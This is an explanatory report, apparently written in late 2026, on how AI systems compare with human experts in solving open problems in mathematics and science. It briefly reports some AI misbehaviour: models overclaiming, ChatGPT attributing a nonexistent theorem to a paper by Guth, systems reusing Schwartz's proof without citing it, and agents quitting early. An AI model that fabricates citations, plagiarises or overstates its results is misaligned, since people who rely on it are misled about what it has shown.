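The best model failed to solve about 86% of the problems, and the others failed on 93% to 98%. But only 44 of the 2,288 completed reviews found no progress. In 2,095 reviews, the judges saw a partial solution, and they rated more than half of those solutions as nontrivial.

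Overclaiming makes failures more work to deal with, because someone has to check which of the confident answers are right. Judged by how often they overclaimed, OpenAI's two models were much easier to work with than the rest. However, the exact percentages are not very reliable. One judge found overclaiming in 30% of GLM-5.3-Flash's answers, while another found it in 93% of the same answers. The 100% for DeepSeek's model comes from a judge that reached a clear verdict on only 18 of the 82 answers.

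The judges are the weakest part of the study. There was no answer key, no human expert checked the verdicts, and all four judges were also among the models being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both OpenAI models their highest scores and each of the other five models its lowest. It may be biased towards its own company's style of argument, or it may be a stricter judge that found more mistakes in weaker work. Without its verdicts, Astra still comes first, but its score falls to 12.6%, and Qwen3.8-Max comes second with 8.1%. All four judges accepted Astra's answers to eight problems, or 9.8%, which is probably the safest figure to quote.

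Li, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that even unanimous judges can all be wrong in the same way. Kimi K3's check of its own work failed in a similar way on one problem, which was to count certain patterns on surfaces such as the Klein bottle, which have no separate inside and outside. Kimi wrote one program to count the patterns and a second, slower one to check the first. The two programs agreed, but only because both contained the same mistaken convention.

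Chance also affected the results, because each model had only one try at each problem. In a side experiment graded by GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max solved five problems without internet access and five with it, but only two problems were solved both times. Internet access did increase the number of substantial partial solutions, from 59 to 68.

### What a partial answer lacks

One of the physics problems shows the usual difference between a complete answer and a partial one. It goes back to Linus Pauling's estimate of how many ways the hydrogen atoms in ice can be arranged. The problem concerns a network of dots joined by lines, in which every dot has the same even number of lines, d. The task is to count the ways of putting an arrow on every line so that each dot has as many arrows coming in as going out.

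Pauling's method treats the dots as if they were independent. With d = 4, the four arrows at a dot can point in 16 ways, and six of these are balanced. A network with n dots has 2n lines, so the arrows can be placed in 2^(2n) ways. Multiplying by 6/16 for each dot gives an estimate of (4 × 6/16)^n, or 1.5^n. The estimate is inexact because neighbouring dots share a line. The open question was whether the error per dot (measured on a logarithmic scale) shrinks to zero as d increases, however large the network is.

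Qwen3.8-Max proved this only for networks whose size stays within a limit that depends on d. For one family of networks, Kimi K3 reduced the question to another estimate that it couldn't prove. Astra tried several approaches, recorded why the early ones covered only special cases, and then found an error bound that depends only on d. All four judges accepted its proof.

Several other failures followed the same pattern. On a problem that required a complete classification of certain algebras, three models used exact computer searches to find algebras that differ over one number system but become the same over a larger one. They couldn't show that their lists were complete, and open problems usually require an answer that covers every case.

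This may be why mathematics looked harder than physics. According to the judge Qwen3.8-Max, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems but only one of the 46 in mathematics, and no other model solved any of the mathematics problems. Li, Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to their choice of problems. Many of the physics problems require extending a particular construction, and one comes from work first posted in 2025. The mathematics problems tend to be broad, long-standing conjectures, such as Goldbach's conjecture from 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Human mathematicians also solve very few famous conjectures each year.

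### The search for high-rank curves

AI systems showed a different kind of limit in a competition they seemed to be winning. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are fractions. Mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are fractions too. For example, the curve y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution. Repeating such steps gives infinitely many solutions.

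On this curve, a single starting solution is enough to produce all the others, so its rank is 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting solutions, and so on. The rank ignores solutions that can produce only finitely many others. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high, and curves of high rank are very hard to find. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* notes that mathematicians' last advance had taken 18 years and brought the record to at least 29.

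Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that two more increases in the record rank of elliptic curves took days with Claude. Someone submitted a curve of rank at least 30 to the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard on 20 August 2026, and Ava Howell submitted one of rank at least 31 three days later. Andrej Dujella's *Rank ≥ 31* credits the second curve to Alpöge and Howell. On 17 October, theHigherGeometer reported that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had taken the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, the only known example.

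The AI-assisted searches that raised the record rank from 29 to 32 relied on a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006 and made it much more productive. They didn't show whether ranks have a maximum. Finding another curve can't settle that, because even a record of 100 would be compatible with a higher limit.

Mathematicians, who had been using the same technique for two decades, also haven't answered the larger question. The competition shows that AI can speed up a search whose results can be clearly scored by a large factor without making progress on the original problem.

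### Which problems resist?

By 4 December 2026, people and AI systems had between them answered three of the seven Millennium Prize problems: the Poincaré conjecture, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. (The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) speaks of an "arduous" journey from the Riemann announcement to human understanding, and the institute has not yet awarded a prize for either of the last two.) These remain open:

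- *P versus NP*, the question about quickly checkable answers.
- *The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture*, which would let mathematicians read off the rank of an elliptic curve from the number of solutions its equation has in finite number systems.
- *The Hodge conjecture*, about shapes defined by polynomial equations. It says, roughly, that if a feature of such a shape passes certain tests, it must come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it.
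- *The mass gap*, the half of the Yang–Mills problem that OpenAI's proof left unsolved.

In September, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* raised expectations that the company would solve a second such problem, apparently the Hodge conjecture. No proof had appeared by early December, and one of the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew in October dealt with a special case of that conjecture.

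Most of the progress on important problems has been on special cases. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to rank problems by comparing them in pairs, so it is only a rough guide to importance. Its 6 October edition listed 238 of the 500 problems as open and another 243 as partly solved. A general statement is harder to prove because the proof must cover the most difficult case, and a solver may not know which case that is.

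But these low rates come mostly from attempts with small budgets. Astra solved more than twice as many of Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős conjectures when it had a larger budget, and the Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 agents. No company has published a success rate for attempts on that scale. The closest evidence is from the first week of September, when OpenAI gave its agents all six Millennium problems that were still open. They solved one, but staff moved agents away from the other five before anyone could know whether more time would have helped. One of those five was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved eleven weeks later.

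## How can AI systems and experts be compared fairly?

Human experts score zero on any list of open problems, because a problem is included only if nobody is known to have solved it. An AI system can therefore only match them or do better. When Adamczewski and Bloom chose their 68 Erdős conjectures in August 2026, people had solved none of them. GPT-6 Astra then solved two on the standard budget. This doesn't show that the AI system is better than human experts, because Bloom would have left out any conjecture that a person had already solved.

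A list of problems that people have just solved has the opposite bias. First Proof, a project led by academic mathematicians, tests AI systems on questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not yet published, so the human contributors together start with ten out of ten. In the second round, in June 2026, four AI systems together solved seven of the ten problems. Nature reported that they "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians", although no mathematician had taken the test. Different people contributed each problem after solving it at their own pace, and nobody knows how many of the other nine they could have solved.

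The organisers' screening made the test even harder for AI. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain that contributors first tried their problems on several public models. They dropped two problems after the models showed that the answers followed quickly from published work, and these models solved none of the remaining ten. Such screening is a sensible way to find out what AI can't yet do, but it provides little evidence about whether AI or human experts are better.

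A made-up example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose that people and AI systems are equally able, and that each group solves a random 30 of the same 100 problems. On average, the two groups have nine solved problems in common. On the 70 problems that people left open, AI systems therefore solve 21 and people solve none. On the 30 that people solved, AI systems solve nine and people solve all 30.

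### Fixing the list first

The remedy is to choose a list of problems on a set date, keep every problem on it, and count how many each side solves afterwards. In the example, both groups would be scored on all 100 problems, giving the correct result of 30 each. With real open problems, both sides start from zero on the chosen date, and any later solution counts, whether a person or an AI system finds it.

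Adamczewski and Bloom's list of problems would work for comparing AI systems with experts. So would the list in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which avoids hand-picked problems by drawing 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. But both groups tested only AI systems, so there are no results yet for people on either list.

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) come closest to scoring both AI systems and human experts. They collected 110 mathematics problems that were open at the start of 2026 and had been solved by September, then examined what the solvers had disclosed about their use of AI.

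| Disclosed role of AI | January–June | July–September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI produced the key mathematics | 14 | 41 | 55 |
| AI assisted, but people get credit for the solution | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| No use of AI disclosed | 6 | 13 | 19 |

AI therefore produced the key mathematics for half of these problems, and its share rose during the year. The figure is probably too high for mathematics as a whole. Yao and colleagues collected the problems after the solutions had appeared, partly by searching public releases of AI-produced solutions. They also needed each problem stated in Lean, which favours the kinds of problem that people had already prepared for AI systems.

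The table also shows that comparing AI with people working without it is becoming artificial. At most 19 of the 110 solutions came from people working without AI, and some of those people may have used it without saying so. The comparison is still useful for measuring what AI can do, but most of the mathematicians in this sample no longer work without AI.

### Conditions of a fair test

A comparison can go wrong even with a fixed list. In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao complained that announcements of AI results leave out the failures and are often unclear about the cost, the amount of human guidance and the overlap with earlier work. A comparison with people has to account for all of these and also define what counts as one competitor.

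AI systems and experts should be tested on the same problems, because a few easy ones can decide the result. Yao and colleagues asked seven AI agents to re-solve 40 of the problems solved in 2026. In the main test, agents had no access to the internet or the literature. They had three hours for each problem and had to write their proofs in Lean, and the best agent solved 7 of the 40. In a second version, agents could read only material from before 6 January, when no solution had been published. Across both versions, the agents had 53 successes, but 44 of them were on the same three problems, all of which people had first solved with short constructions. Only nine were on other problems.

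Counting failed attempts as well as successes can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, whereas Jenne and colleagues got proposed solutions to only 125 from publicly available models. But OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems with its unreleased model, a rate of 9.3%, while Jenne and colleagues had tried only 200, a rate of about 60%. The 60% includes wrong answers, since only AI models checked the solutions, and they rejected about one in six. Jenne and colleagues' problems were also probably easier than OpenAI's, because they were conjectures from recent papers, so we can't tell from these rates which model is better.

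Access to tools and literature matters even more. When Yao and colleagues let the agents use the live web, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol solved 27 of the 40 problems, up from 7 without it. Most of this was retrieval, because in 167 of the agents' 181 successes on the live web, the agent had opened a page with the solution. For example, agents solved Erdős Problem 152 in none of 28 attempts without the live web and in 11 of 14 with it. An expert could also have looked up the answer, so the live-web score doesn't show whether an agent or an expert would have found it first.

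A model without internet access may still have learned the solution in training, so Yao and colleagues also calculated a "clean" score for each model. They excluded problems that had appeared with a solution before the model's training data ended, and problems that the same company's models had already solved. This left 15 of the 40 problems for GPT-6.1-sol, which solved 4 of them. That rate is higher than 7 in 40, but with so few problems the difference could easily be due to chance.

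A score is also hard to interpret without knowing how much time and money it took. In First Proof's third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program for directing Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888, according to First Proof (2026). An expert who could solve eight would outscore Astra but not ProofCouncil, which cost 52 times as much.

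Results from people and machines often have to meet different standards to be accepted. Some of the counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues collected refuted only the wording of a conjecture. One was a graph with a single dot, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who posed these conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases, and a mathematician who noticed the slip would suggest a correction and carry on with the intended problem. Counting these counterexamples as solutions makes AI look more capable than it is.

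The First Proof referees were lenient in a different way. One of the June problems resembled a theorem that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already published, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Two of them reused his labels without citing his paper. The referees passed these answers because the mathematics was correct, but Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such work "would have been flagged for plagiarism". A test that accepts only Lean proofs is stricter than journal review, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail if Lean's library lacks a standard theorem that the argument needs.

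Finally, competitors should be of the same kind. The best of many runs should be compared with the best expert, and all AI systems with the whole profession. Liu describes a case where the answer depends on which competitor is chosen. Three researchers asked GPT-6 Astra Pro for the new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in an ordinary chat window, and made no progress even after many rounds of guidance. Pharos's agents found the proof without guidance in a 20-hour run, and in less than 12 hours when experts gave them hints at the start.

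First Proof's results also look better if one pools the systems.

| Round | Solved by the best single system | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | At least 5 of 10, by OpenAI's own estimate | At least 6 |
| June 2026 | 6 of 10 | 7 |
| October 2026 | 9 of 10 | 10 |

The February figures are the least reliable. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) published ten questions and kept the answers encrypted while anyone could try to solve them. The Harvard Mathematics Department recalls that nobody formally graded the submissions and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much mathematicians had helped. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. The company first thought a sixth answer was also probably right, but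 the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis convinced it otherwise.

From June, the organisers ran the systems themselves, with no human input and a 24-hour limit, and experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. ProofCouncil solved six problems in June and might have solved a seventh, but a technical fault stopped it from answering one. In October the organisers began to give wrong answers negative scores because people have to spend time reading them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the rest, while a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the June and October results into one success rate, because both the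 problems and the scoring changed.

The table doesn't include human results. OpenAI guessed that a university department with the right specialists could solve many of the February problems in a week. A department is a reasonable comparison for a system that covers every field, but nobody has asked a department to try the problems.

### Performance and competence

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons between people and machines should separate competence, what a solver is capable of, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A capable solver can perform badly because the instructions are unclear or a tool is unfamiliar. For example, a number theorist who had never used Lean would score zero on Adamczewski and Bloom's test, but it would be wrong to conclude that she couldn't prove theorems.

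AI agents can score below their ability because they give up early. When Yao and colleagues let the agents decide when to stop, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents typically ended an attempt within about four minutes, although they had three hours. The researchers then reran the closed-book test, repeatedly resuming each session and telling the agent how much time was left. GPT-6.1-sol's score rose from 2 to 7, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 0 to 4. The second run gave the models no new knowledge, so their first scores had understated what they could do.

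Even the second scores are weak evidence of how competent AI is as a whole. AI systems had originally supplied the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 problems. Those earlier successes must have depended on something the test didn't provide, such as a stronger model, more time, help from people or repeated attempts.

Someone could excuse any failure by blaming an obstacle and insisting that the ability is there. Such a claim is credible only if the solver succeeds once the obstacle is removed. With more persistence, GPT-6.1-sol succeeded, but the score of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 2 to 0. Most of Claude's longer attempts also stalled, with the agent repeating that it could make no progress.

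Good performance can also be misleading. For example, agents with access to the live web solved Problem 152 after finding a page that led to the published proof.

### Experts and models on the same tasks

Unlike the tests described so far, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave experts and AI systems the same problems under the same rules. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model on, and recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The researchers made at least two attempts at each task, and nearly every model made six.

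The person or model only designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code without knowing whether it was working for a person or a model. Experts with good ideas therefore didn't lose points for slow programming, the sort of obstacle Firestone has in mind. Both sides could use one high-end computer chip for 40 hours within a 120-hour period.

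Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently the experts and the models used the chip. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely between the eight tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, was 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert, so the same test would have narrowly favoured the best expert a little earlier in the year.

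Jaffe and Sherburn's design breaks two of the conditions, both in the experts' favour. It compares the average of a model's runs with the best human attempt at each task, so the units don't match. The budgets also differ, because an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay at $119 an hour, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the cost of one expert attempt, the study could have run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and kept the best result.

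Other features favour the models. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, though many of them probably would at work. The tasks also gave quick, reliable scores, which research problems seldom do. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. No expert tried the harder version, and if their results had also suffered, 0.54 overstates the model's disadvantage.

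The records also show a difference in method that a single score does not capture. The best experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much its score varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

Li, Yang and colleagues found very few new ideas in AI agents' work, but had no human solutions to compare it with. TasteVal provides that comparison, and it shows that experts don't invent much on tasks like these either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions and all the experts' submissions by originality. By its classification, none of the models' or experts' submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the experts' submissions (72%) combined published components,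 20% followed a standard recipe, and 8% changed a component's structure.

A study of programming contests seems to give the opposite result. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI agents on ten contests from Kaggle, where people compete to write the program that makes the most accurate predictions. The agents ran on GPT-5 or on Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, and had eight hours per run. To measure what Boden calls H-creativity, the researchers had GPT-5 compare each solution with the most similar public human entries. Each contest had between 877 and 3,747 of these entries. The researchers did the same for medal-winning human programs. The agents' solutions were more novel than the medal winners' but performed worse.

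This could mean that the agents have original ideas and can't make them work, as Bhushan and colleagues conclude. But unequal access to earlier work might also explain why the agents scored higher on novelty and lower on accuracy. The medal-winning programs in the study date from after each contest had ended, when their authors could see the rankings and read everyone else's ideas. Borrowing the best of those ideas would raise a program's accuracy but lower its novelty score, since GPT-5 judged novelty by comparison with those same public entries.

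The contest study also excluded programs that failed to run or produce a valid score, which made up 55% of GPT-5's attempts and 74% of Qwen's. Creativity in Boden's sense requires an idea to be useful as well as unusual, so counting these attempts would make the agents look less creative.

### One AI run and one expert-year

First Proof's June round allows a rough comparison between one AI run and a year of expert work. In the AI run, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted each of the ten problems once. The run cost $117 and produced five acceptable solutions. For six of the problems, the contributors reported how long the solution had taken them or estimated how long it would take somebody else. The table converts their answers into working days, counting five days to a week and twenty to a month.

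| Field | Contributors' report | Working days | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Several days, two people | 4 | Solved |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of one person's time | 3.3 | Failed |
| Random differential equations | 4–5 weeks, three people | 22.5 | Failed |
| Lattices | 4–5 months, two people | 90 | Solved |
| Combinatorial topology | 3–4 hours, three people | 0.5 | Solved |
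| Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong doctoral student (an estimate) | 12.5 | Failed |

The problems that took people longest were not the hardest for ChatGPT. It solved the lattice problem, which had taken two mathematicians several months. It and the other three systems failed on the geometry problem, which had taken Larry Guth about three days' work. ChatGPT's answer quoted a theorem that would have solved the geometry problem and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem.

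At the contributors' speed, the six problems would take 133 days. An expert working at that speed could solve about 11 similar problems in a year of 240 working days, compared with the AI run's five. This assumes that the right specialist works on each problem. No individual could keep up that rate across six fields, whereas the model switched fields without slowing down.

The result depends heavily on the other assumptions:

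| Assumption | Solved in one expert-year | Solved in one AI run |
|---|---|---|
| Each team counts as one person | 11 | 5 of 10 |
| Every member of a team counts, working full time | 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Every member counts, but without the lattice problem | 13 | 4 of 9 |
| Every member counts, and half of experts' time goes on problems they never solve | 3 | 5 of 10 |

The last assumption may be the most realistic, because the contributors reported only the time they spent on problems they solved. An expert-year and an AI run therefore solve roughly the same number of problems, though either could be ahead by a factor of two or three. The comparison also depends on how the problems were selected. All of them had human solutions of at most eight pages, and several AI models had failed to solve each one during screening.

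The difference in cost is much clearer, even after paying people to check the AI's answers. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used, an expert-year costs about $228,000. With the first two assumptions, each human solution costs between $21,000 and $43,000. ChatGPT's correct solutions cost $23 each in computing, but someone had to find out which five of the ten answers were correct. Thirty referees met for two days to grade 39 answers, or about a day and a half of expert time per answer. At that rate, checking all ten of ChatGPT's answers costs nearly $15,000, which brings the cost of each correct solution to about $3,000. Human solutions need checking too, but since nearly all of them are right, this adds only about $1,500 to each.

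On these figures, the AI solutions were between seven and fifteen times cheaper. The ratio hardly depends on the experts' wage, because nearly all of the AI's cost is also expert time. But with a success rate of only one in ten, each correct solution would have cost about $15,000, and the AI's advantage would have nearly disappeared.

A single run or expert-year is too small a unit for comparing AI systems with experts on major problems. OpenAI's agents used about $15 million worth of computing in September on all their problems, which would pay for about 66 expert-years. Suppose, as before, that an able mathematician has a 0.01% chance of solving a famous conjecture in a year. The chance of solving one in 66 years of work would then be about 0.7%, or 6% if the yearly chance were ten times higher. The agents solved one of the six Millennium problems they tried, and the unforced Euler problem.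 But the $15 million excludes the cost of developing the model. It also excludes the years Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa spent on work that made it seem possible for singularities to form under an outside force.

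## Does success in mathematics carry over to sciences that need experiments?

Nearly all the famous problems that AI systems solved in 2026 were in mathematics or theoretical computer science. These fields suit AI because nobody has to collect new data to prove a theorem, and because checking a proof is cheap. A computer needed about three minutes to check Alpöge's theorems with con-leche. A new drug can take up to 15 years and $2.6 billion to develop, as Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

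When ideas can be checked quickly and at little expense, reinforcement learning is easier, and a system can try many ideas and keep the one that works. In biomedicine, by contrast, each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative" (Zitnik 2026, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one idea in a hundred is right. Testing all hundred one after another takes under two hours if each check takes a minute, but nearly two years if each takes a week. Experiments can also mislead. If a laboratory test passes 80% of right ideas and 5% of wrong ones, an average of 0.8 right ideas and about five wrong ones will pass. An idea that passes therefore has only about a 14% chance of being right, whereas a proof that several Lean checkers accept is almost certainly correct.

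Some scientific problems are more like mathematics than others. The University of Michigan's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a public list of open problems compiled with OpenAI and two US national laboratories, divides them into three classes:

- *Reasoning.* The answer follows from data and theories that scientists already have, but nobody has put them together.
- *Computation.* Scientists have a model they trust, and need to search an enormous number of possibilities with it.
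- *Measurement.* The existing data fit several answers, or the models aren't good enough, so somebody has to do new experiments.

The atlas leaves out problems that need new measurements. Its founders suspect that a meaningful fraction of important problems don't need any, but they add that nobody has yet studied this systematically.

### Reasoning from what is known

The best-known test of AI reasoning in biology concerns how genes for antibiotic resistance spread between bacteria. Some of these genes travel on pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which move from cell to cell inside protein shells, much like phages (the viruses that infect bacteria). A phage's tail determines which bacteria it can enter, so biologists were puzzled to find cf-PICIs in many different species. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that its researchers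 found that cf-PICIs build their own shells but take tails from unrelated phages, and a different tail can get them into a different species.

Before publishing this, the team asked Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents running on the company's Gemini model, how cf-PICIs could spread so widely. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism the team had confirmed. José Penadés, one of the team's leaders, was so astonished that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research. Google said it didn't, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

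That headline makes the comparison look more lopsided than it was. The biologists spent much of their time testing the idea in experiments, and Co-Scientist did none of these. Even if it had proposed the mechanism first, somebody would still have had to confirm it in a laboratory. The biologists had also given it a related finding of their own, as sceptics pointed out in 2025. But the test was cleverly designed, because validating an AI hypothesis can take decades and the biologists avoided the wait by asking a question whose answer they had already confirmed but not yet published.

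Co-Scientist's agents propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and try to improve the winners. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, asked experts to rank its answers to 11 biomedical problems against those of three ordinary language models, with 1 as the best. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight.

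Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, looks for discoveries in data that scientists have already collected. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and for up to 12 hours its agents analyse the data, read papers and record what they learn in a shared store. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports seven discoveries. Three reproduced existing findings, and the other four added something new, such as statistical evidence that an enzyme called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart.

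When scientists checked 102 statements from three reports by the AI system Kosmos, they found it weakest at drawing scientific conclusions from its results. Without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited, they could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those based on the literature. Only 57.9% (11 of 19) of the statements that interpreted the two together were accurate.

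Mitchener and colleagues also estimated how much work Kosmos saves. An average run reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 analyses. If an expert needs 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, that comes to 707 hours, or about four months of full-time work. The research groups who supplied the problems guessed about six months. Both figures measure effort, but an expert might have reached the same finding after reading fifty well-chosen papers. Someone also has to spend time finding Kosmos's wrong interpretations, which reduces the savings.

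In one of the seven projects, Kosmos reached a question that reasoning could not settle without new measurements. Cooling the brain can protect it from injury, and Kosmos received chemical measurements from the brains of cooled and uncooled mice. Like the scientists who collected the data, it concluded that cooled brains save energy by recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of the 15 chemicals it ranked highest were the same as theirs. Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brains were making new building blocks from scratch. However, the data included only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, which is not enough to work out how fast the brain was producing it.

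A large biological search in 2026 ran into the same limit. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude agents had found an unknown group of enzymes "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched a huge DNA database, according to Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*. Like CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing, the system has unusual repeated sequences. Nobody yet knows what it does or whether it is useful.

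Whether Claude made the discovery on its own is also in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports an objection from an expert at the University of Copenhagen, who says his group had already shown Claude matching results from their own work. Buckmaster had raised the same worry about OpenAI earlier that month. If the expert is right, the enzymes had already been discovered, and Claude may already have encountered them.

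Many problems in theoretical physics need only reasoning, and AI does fairly well on them, as OpenProblemBench and the Yang–Mills proof showed. In a cheaper example, discussed by the theoretical physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons, the program Claude Science did about $1,000 of work and produced "a significant next step in an ongoing research program". Claude followed a difficult but established method without much guidance. The blogger was not surprised, and thought the result showed little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

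Physicists disagree about how far AI's success in mathematics will carry over to their field. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at a meeting that Physics World covered, argued that language models give "the consensus response to hard questions" and can't give any other. The unit distance result is evidence against this, because OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture that almost every expert believed. But the model had a proof, which could persuade them within days. Neither physicists nor AI systems have a comparable way to show that the consensus in quantum gravity is wrong.

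### Searching with a trusted model

The standard example of AI solving a scientific problem by computation, predicting the shapes of proteins, predates today's agents. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Finding a single shape in a laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. For about fifty years scientists had tried to predict shapes from the amino acid sequence alone. Kohli (2026), who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, recounts in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* how the company's AlphaFold 2 essentially succeeded in 2020. Researchers tested it on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet released, so it could not have looked up the answers.

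AlphaFold has since predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Its predictions did not show how proteins change shape as they work, or what most of them do. It also depended on decades of laboratory measurements as training data. Few other fields had such a large and reliable collection of known answers.

AI results can be overstated when the check on them is weaker, as in materials science. GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, learned to estimate whether the atoms in a proposed crystal would hold together. It proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them were stable. Kohli equates this to 800 years of scientific progress, but that counts predicted materials as if they had already been made. He acknowledges that people still have to make and test the most promising ones.

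In the most publicised attempt to make such materials automatically, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, announced in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new materials. Most of the compounds were probably already known, with atoms arranged less regularly than the computer had predicted, and the laboratory's software had misread the X-ray patterns. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) still describes the compounds as new, despite the refutation.

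Designing proteins has gone better, partly because a laboratory can quickly measure whether a design works. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein, and a binder is a small protein designed to do this. Engineers used to need months of computing and screening for each target protein. Specialised AI models have sped this up, but experts still spend days or weeks running them, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude ran these models itself. Adaptyv Bio, a testing company, then made the proteins and measured whether they attached to their targets.

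eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs for a target called RBX1 worked, compared with 3.7% of human entrants' designs in an earlier public competition on the same target. If each design succeeds or fails independently, Claude would need to make six to have a 95% chance that at least one works, and the average competitor would need about 80. That is a large practical advantage because laboratories charge for every protein they make.

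This comparison doesn't show that Claude is ten times better than an expert, because anyone could enter the competition and its average includes people much weaker than the best. The entrants also worked earlier, probably with older design software. A binder is only the first step towards a medicine, which also has to be safe, reach the right part of the body and help patients.

### Problems that need new measurements

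Some AI systems now take part in the whole cycle of proposing an experiment, interpreting its results and choosing the next one. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. Certain cells at the back of the eye normally swallow debris, but in this disease they fail to. Robin proposed helping them with a class of drugs called ROCK inhibitors. People tested the compounds it suggested, and Robin analysed the results and proposed others. The best was ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for another eye disease. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment, which suggested that a gene called ABCA1 is part of how the drug works, as Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* summarises.

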